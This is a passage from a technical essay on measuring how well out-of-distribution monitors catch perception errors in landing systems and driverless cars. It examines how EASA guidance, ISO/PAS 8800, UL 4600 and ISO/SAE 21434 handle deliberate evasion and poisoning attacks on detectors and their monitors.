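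An assessor could ask an applicant to present results in the same format, with safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for each monitor alone and in combination. The test's own figures would be weak evidence for a real aircraft, because the images are synthetic and the test treats each one separately, whereas a landing system receives a sequence. The overlap rule is also strict, so a 20-pixel box that is off by five pixels would count as wrong even if the resulting position error were harmless. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for use in safety-critical systems.

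### Causes shared by the model and the monitor

A condition that makes the detector fail more often can also make the monitor miss a larger share of those errors. Suppose low sun occurs in 10 per cent of a driverless car's encounters. In other light, the detector makes 5 hazardous errors per 100,000 encounters and the monitor misses 40 per cent of them. In low sun, the detector makes 55 per 100,000 and the monitor misses 70 per cent.

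A team that weighted the two miss rates by traffic would get an average of 43 per cent and claim a coverage of 57 per cent. But more than half of the errors occur in low sun. The correct calculation weights the miss rates by errors:

(4.5 × 0.4 + 5.5 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.565

so the coverage is only about 44 per cent. The team can avoid this mistake by measuring coverage on a representative sample of the detector's errors, and find the shared cause by breaking the result down by condition.

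The landing study contains a likely example. As Dario and colleagues increased the noise in the images, the share of the detector's outputs that were wrong rose from 32 to 82 per cent. The coverage of the internal features monitor fell from 12 to 6 per cent, perhaps because the noise disturbed the features on which both depend. The coverage of the image properties monitor, which does not use the network, did not fall in this way. But when they increased the brightness, the coverage of the internal features monitor rose from 23 to 34 per cent, so a team has to test each condition separately.

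*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together because one cause can make several fail at once. For the driverless car, this would include testing the detector, the monitor and the braking function together in low sun.

### The wider record

Few published results come as close to a safety claim as the landing study. In their review, Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who judge safety by an OOD detector's recall or accuracy. Even a system that works 99 per cent of the time can cause serious hazards in the remaining 1 per cent. They also find only limited work on verifying OOD detection in safety-critical domains and call for standard metrics.

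Results also transfer poorly from one test to another. According to the review, performance depends heavily on which OOD samples researchers choose. In one comparison of several scoring methods, none was best across all data sets and models. Detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones than with obviously strange ones. A monitor that separates street scenes from pictures of frogs may therefore be poor at flagging an image of a person half hidden by a load.

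An OOD detector can also react to differences that do not matter. In the review's example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under a black one. A flag raised too late is useless, but very few of the papers in the review report computing times, and even fewer consider the worst-case time.

An assessor could cite the review when refusing to accept a published benchmark score in place of tests on the manufacturer's own detector, but could not use it as evidence for a particular monitor.

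### From a test result to a claim

For the illustrative car, the most direct test would record every hazardous error in a fixed period of ordinary driving and check which ones the monitor flagged in time. Suppose the fleet has 4.5 million encounters, and the team uses laser data to find 450 hazardous errors, of which the monitor flagged 198 in time. The estimated coverage is 44 per cent, and the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least about 40 per cent.

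The team can estimate the remaining risk directly from the 252 unflagged errors, without multiplying this coverage by the detector's error rate. The team can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 6.2 errors per 100,000 encounters go unflagged. The claim covers this detector and monitor at this threshold, on streets like those in the test. It also assumes that the laser data revealed every hazardous error, so the team should check a sample of the recordings by hand. If the safety case also relies on the car's reaction, the team also has to count the flagged errors after which the car still failed to avoid harm.

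## Deliberate attacks and the limits of coverage claims

A manufacturer measures a monitor's error coverage on a sample of errors, but an attacker chooses the input. A monitor that flags 99 per cent of a pedestrian detector's dangerous errors in ordinary traffic may therefore flag none of the errors an attacker causes. EASA's *Concept Paper* has three objectives on attacks against machine learning. UL 4600 leaves most of the work on such attacks to a separate security plan, and the published outline of ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading on them.

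### Sampled errors and chosen errors

Error coverage is an average. If pᵢ is the share of dangerous errors that belong to kind i, and fᵢ is the share of that kind that the monitor flags in time, then

c = Σᵢ pᵢ·fᵢ

Suppose the monitor always flags the kinds of error that make up 99 per cent of all errors and never flags the rest. Its coverage is 99 per cent in ordinary traffic but zero against an attacker who can reproduce one of the unflagged kinds at will, because the rarity of that kind no longer matters. A larger sample of ordinary errors would not solve this. Even if the monitor flags all 299 errors in a sample, which supports a claim of at least 99 per cent coverage, it may still miss one error in a hundred, and an attacker needs to reproduce only one kind of error that it misses.

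The statistical guarantees for the model have the same limit. EASA points out that the errors these guarantees bound are "quantities on average", and a scene that someone has altered to mislead the network is not a random draw from the distribution the guarantees assume.

Researchers have evaded detectors when they knew which one protected a model, and EASA accepts that no commonly recognised protection measure has proved effective in all cases.

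The effect on the car's risk depends on how often attacks succeed. Let m be the detector's rate of dangerous misses in ordinary traffic, a the rate of misses that attackers cause, and cₐ the share of those that the monitor flags in time. The rate of unflagged misses is

r = m(1 − c) + a(1 − cₐ)

With ten ordinary misses per million encounters and 99 per cent coverage, the first term is 0.1 per million. If there is also one attack per million encounters and the monitor never flags attacks, the total rises to 1.1, above the target of one per million. If the monitor flagged half of the attacks, the total would be 0.6 and the car would meet the target.

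However, *a* has no stable value. A fleet of 5,000 cars with 200 encounters each per day has a million encounters a day, so the target allows 0.9 unflagged attacks a day. A single altered crossing where 20 of those cars meet a pedestrian could exceed that limit many times over, even if the fleet had no attacks the day before. EASA warns that the initial protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

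An attacker might also want to trigger the monitor. False flags that stop many cars would block streets without lowering the monitor's error coverage. EASA's guidance for organisations mentions denial of service, including inputs designed to increase a model's computation time. Such inputs could make a learned monitor raise its flags too late.

### EASA's three security objectives

In 2020, EASA amended its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft to cover safety risks from security threats, such as "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Under the guidance in AMC 20-42, the applicant assesses these risks, reduces them to an acceptable level, and verifies the result through a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness tests and reviews. EASA also applies AMC 20-42 to airborne systems with machine learning and adds three objectives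 for them.

Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the information security risks that affect safety for each AI-based system or subsystem and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning. EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack:

- evasion, in which small changes to the input cause large changes in the output
- poisoning, in which the attacker alters data to steer the model's behaviour
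- "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker studies the model's responses to chosen inputs, possibly to prepare a more harmful attack

The applicant should consider these threats to the runway detector's monitor as well as to its network. If the monitor is an autoencoder, poisoned training images could cause it to accept inputs it should flag.

Under IS-02, the applicant documents how it will mitigate these risks. EASA refers to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for controls specific to machine learning. EASA notes that some of these controls appear to match learning assurance objectives, so an applicant may be able to use some of the same work for both.

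Under IS-03, the applicant validates and verifies that the controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level, "taking into account the specific threat under consideration". If the applicant names an OOD monitor as a control against evasion, it needs evidence that the monitor works against evasion. A good detection rate on images of snow and fog would not be enough. However, if the monitor appears only in the safety assessment and is not used as a security control, the applicant could meet IS-03 without this evidence by testing other controls.

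For evasion tests, EASA refers to "MOC LM-13-1", apparently the means of compliance that it prints as MOC LM-13. Objective LM-13 concerns the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions. EASA lists OOD test cases and "adversarial" test cases separately, so passing one set does not replace testing on the other. The adversarial cases do not come from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour. EASA considers formal methods promising for finding them, although in current research they seem limited to local evaluations. The applicant can then add the cases found to the training data and retrain the model.

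An applicant can satisfy LM-13 by testing the model with the monitor switched off. The means of compliance for IMP-10, which covers the version of the model that runs on the aircraft, mention OOD test cases but not adversarial ones. An applicant who wants to know how well the installed monitor handles altered images therefore has to plan a separate test, most naturally under IS-03.

Because protection may fail, EASA wants systems with an AI/ML constituent to be resilient and to fail safely and securely when they meet new kinds of attack. The traditional backup that EASA suggests for unexplained model errors seems to suit this purpose. But EASA rules out using it to make up for partly met information security objectives, because safety risk mitigation is "not aimed at compensating partial coverage" of them.

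Suppose the applicant finds no convincing control against evasion of the runway detector and points to its existing safety risk mitigation, a comparison with satellite navigation. Under EASA's rule, the applicant cannot use that comparison to justify the missing security work. It could instead propose the comparison as a security control under IS-02 and verify it under IS-03. The tests would then have to include an attacker who interferes with both the satellite signal and the image. The two sources may rarely fail together by chance, as stated in the safety assessment, but an attacker could try to make them fail together.

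It is unclear whether an applicant's security assessment should include physical changes to the scene. Someone who alters the view of the runway does not interact electronically with the aircraft, so the phrase about electronic interaction in the certification specifications fits this case badly. IS-01 is broader because it covers AI-specific threats that affect safety. An applicant would do well to settle the question with EASA early.

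### ISO/PAS 8800 and the handover to ISO/SAE 21434

An evasion attack does not fit easily into either of the categories that ISO/PAS 8800 takes from older safety standards, malfunction and functional insufficiency. It is hardly a malfunction, because nothing in the detector is broken. It does exploit a functional insufficiency, but an attacker exposes that weakness deliberately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, notes that ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, but lists ISO/SAE 21434 separately as the security standard for vehicles.

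The contents list that ISO published with the 2024 edition has no heading on security or attacks. The closest is a subclause on safe operation guidance and misuse prevention in the field. Annex G of the ISO draft from August 2024 also has a heading on robust learning, which is training that makes a model less sensitive to disturbances. These sometimes include adversarial ones, so the passage may touch on attacks. A clause can cover a subject that its heading doesn't mention, so the lack of a heading is only weak evidence that the document omits attacks.

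The introduction does not mention a handover to security work either. In it, ISO explains how the document relates to five other publications, and ISO/SAE 21434 is not among them. The omission is not very surprising, since the list concerns publications on AI safety, but a safety engineer who starts from the introduction would not learn when to call in the security team.

In contrast, Automotive IQ's trade-press article *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as emphasising robust cybersecurity measures that protect AI algorithms and vehicle communications from malicious attacks. The passage cites no clause, so a manufacturer should find the requirement in the standard itself before relying on it.

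In practice, the work would go to the team that applies ISO/SAE 21434. According to BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering*, that standard sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe a specific technology or solution, so a security team can choose an OOD monitor as a control, but the standard assigns it no particular value.

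### UL 4600 and the security plan

UL explicitly places the details of information security outside the scope of UL 4600, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some prompt elements that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. Those prompt elements could plausibly cover an attack on a learned detector, so they are a sensible first place for a manufacturer to look.

The scope of UL 4600 includes malicious physical acts, such as damaging a sensor, and misleading sensor data. If an attacker alters the scene in front of the driverless car, the manufacturer apparently has to address this in the safety case, whereas tampering with the image inside the car's electronics falls mostly under the security plan. In both cases, the monitor receives an image the attacker has chosen, and the same weakness could defeat it.

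An independent assessor has good grounds to question whether a coverage figure from ordinary traffic applies to physical attacks. The manufacturer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite malicious physical acts, which the 99 per cent figure does not address. The manufacturer could try to exclude altered scenes from the ODD, as in UL's snow example, but would then have to argue that they are rare. That is harder to establish for attacks than for snow, because attacks can become more frequent once someone discovers a weakness in the car.

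Since UL 4600 lets a safety case draw on other standards, a security team's test under ISO/SAE 21434 could support the claim about the monitor. UL 4600's scope statement does not specify which results the safety and security teams must exchange.

### What each document leaves open

| Question | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the manufacturer consider evasion? | IS-01 covers AI-specific threats, and evasion is one of the suggested examples | No heading mentions it | Physical attacks belong in the safety case, and the security plan covers most others |
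| Must it restate the monitor's coverage for an attacker? | No, but IS-03 calls for proof of effectiveness if the monitor is a security control | No heading suggests this | The scope statement does not ask for it |
| Must it state what the attacker knows? | IS-01 to IS-03 do not ask for it | No heading suggests this | The scope statement does not ask for it |
| Who owns the claim if the monitor serves both purposes? | The applicant is responsible for both, but none of the three objectives assigns the figure | No heading suggests an answer | The scope statement does not settle it |

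The entries for ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are based on the published outline and the scope statement, so a manufacturer should check them against the full texts.

Any coverage claim should state separately what the attacker knows about the monitor, because this can change the result completely. Suppose testers who do not know that the car has a monitor prepare 100 altered images that mislead the pedestrian detector, and the monitor flags 90 of them. A second group, who know how the monitor works, prepare another 100, and it flags five. The manufacturer could correctly report coverage against deliberate attacks as either 90 per cent or 5 per cent. Unless the claim records what the testers knew, an assessor cannot tell which test a figure comes from.

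Ownership of the monitor matters because safety and security can require different settings. The safety team might choose a high threshold to avoid needless stops, while the security team might prefer a low one to catch small alterations. If either team changes the threshold, the other team's evidence no longer applies.

### Whether the security process already covers this

A security engineer could reply that a safety document does not need to repeat any of this. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, ISO/SAE 21434 already calls for threat analysis, security goals and verification. A competent threat analysis should find evasion. Security teams also commonly rate an attack by the time, expertise and inside knowledge it requires, so they may already have documented the attacker's knowledge. Handling attacks only in the security process would also spare manufacturers two sets of rules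 that might conflict.

This reply is convincing about finding the threat but less convincing about testing the monitor. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), slides from an automotive engineering company, calls the verification and validation requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 "very high-level". A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is meant to add guidance, but it will be informative only. A security team could therefore follow the standard and still have considerable freedom in how it tests the monitor.

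The safety case also has to take account of security test results. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of researchers and engineers from companies including NVIDIA, Siemens and Waymo. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UNECE R155, the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, provide no clear method for including security risks in safety assessments. They reported that companies had developed their own protocols, with inconsistent results, and that safety and security teams often worked in isolation.

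The seminar is useful evidence because its participants included people who do this work, but it was not a survey of the industry, and it took place in April 2024, eight months before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity, but a company can satisfy that requirement by holding regular meetings, even if nobody discusses the monitor's coverage at them.

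The reply is stronger in aviation because IS-01 concerns security risks that affect safety, and EASA can examine both the safety assessment and the security evidence for the same aircraft. An EASA specialist who finds the monitor in both can ask for an explanation.

### A 99 per cent claim and a listed threat

The gap is easiest to see when both of a company's teams do their work properly. The safety team for the driverless car collects 299 independent dangerous errors from ordinary traffic, and the monitor flags all of them in time. The assessor checks the sample, the threshold and the software version, and accepts a claim of at least 99 per cent coverage, which is sound for ordinary traffic.

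The security team's threat analysis lists evasion of the pedestrian detector. The team finds the monitor among the existing controls and cites the accepted 99 per cent figure as evidence that it works. It then rates the remaining risk as low and closes the entry. In the safety case, the safety team writes that the security plan deals with deliberate attacks. Each team relies on the other's document, and nobody has tested the monitor on an image made to mislead it.

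The public outline of ISO/PAS 8800 contains no requirement that would make the two teams compare these entries. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer has a security plan, so the problem may go unnoticed unless the assessor asks about malicious physical acts. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team has a threat, a control and some evidence. In an equivalent aircraft project, EASA's IS-03 would give a reviewer the best chance of catching the mistake, because errors recorded on ordinary flights do not reflect the specific threat.

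The safety team could prevent this misunderstanding by stating its claim more precisely: the monitor flags at least 99 per cent of dangerous errors in ordinary traffic, and the manufacturer claims no credit for it against deliberate attacks. The security team could then no longer reuse the figure. It would have to run its own tests of the monitor, state what its testers knew, and report the result separately.

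Even a well-tested coverage claim may lose its support when the detector is retrained. Suppose an outside researcher reports a way to mislead the detector, and the security team retrains it within a week. The 299 cases then no longer support the claim of 99 per cent coverage. If the new detector also makes ten dangerous misses per million encounters, a fleet with a million encounters a day would need about 30 days to collect another 299. In the meantime, the manufacturer has to leave a known weakness open, operate without a valid coverage claim, or restrict where the cars drive.

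Troubitsyna and colleagues identify this conflict between frequent security updates and safety engineering's traditional preference for minimal changes as a key challenge. They also say that safety is compositional while security is not. The safety team can combine a detector's error rate with a monitor's coverage if both figures describe the same errors, but that calculation doesn't hold against an attacker who looks for inputs on which both fail.

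### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Troubitsyna and colleagues call for integrated safety and security architectures and common guidelines for assessing how cyberattacks affect safety. More recent work addresses parts of this proposal.

HORIBA MIRA describes two concepts from ISO/SAE PAS 8475. A company can use a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to help justify how broad and deep its security work should be, from the security goals down through the requirements. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) applies to specific controls. If the security team uses the monitor as a control, a TAF could record how difficult an attack must remain with the monitor in place. This would give the monitor its own target for attack resistance, but that target would be a different quantity from error coverage. A high CAL would show that the team worked rigorously, but not how many attacks the monitor flags.

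Two EU regulations also give aviation organisations new duties concerning information security risks that could affect aviation safety. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1645 has applied since 16 October 2025, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203 follows in 2026. In preparation, EASA wants organisations to assess these risks continuously during the design, production and operation of machine-learning applications, and to let suppliers, users and other third parties report vulnerabilities. For the runway detector, this should make it clearer which organisation must respond when someone reports a weakness in the monitor, but it does not require a new coverage figure.

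Research on road vehicles is beginning to consider safety and cybersecurity together. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) concerns perception in automated driving and cites both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434, along with studies of physical attacks on traffic-light detectors and other vision networks. A risk assessment using both standards could list an unusual pedestrian and a deliberately altered scene as threats to the same detector.

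*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* surveys safety, robustness, privacy and security together, and recommends trace evidence and release gates, which are checks a product must pass before the developer puts it into service. A manufacturer could use a release gate to hold back each new version of the detector until both teams had signed off the monitor's coverage, with one figure for ordinary traffic and another for attackers with a stated level of knowledge.
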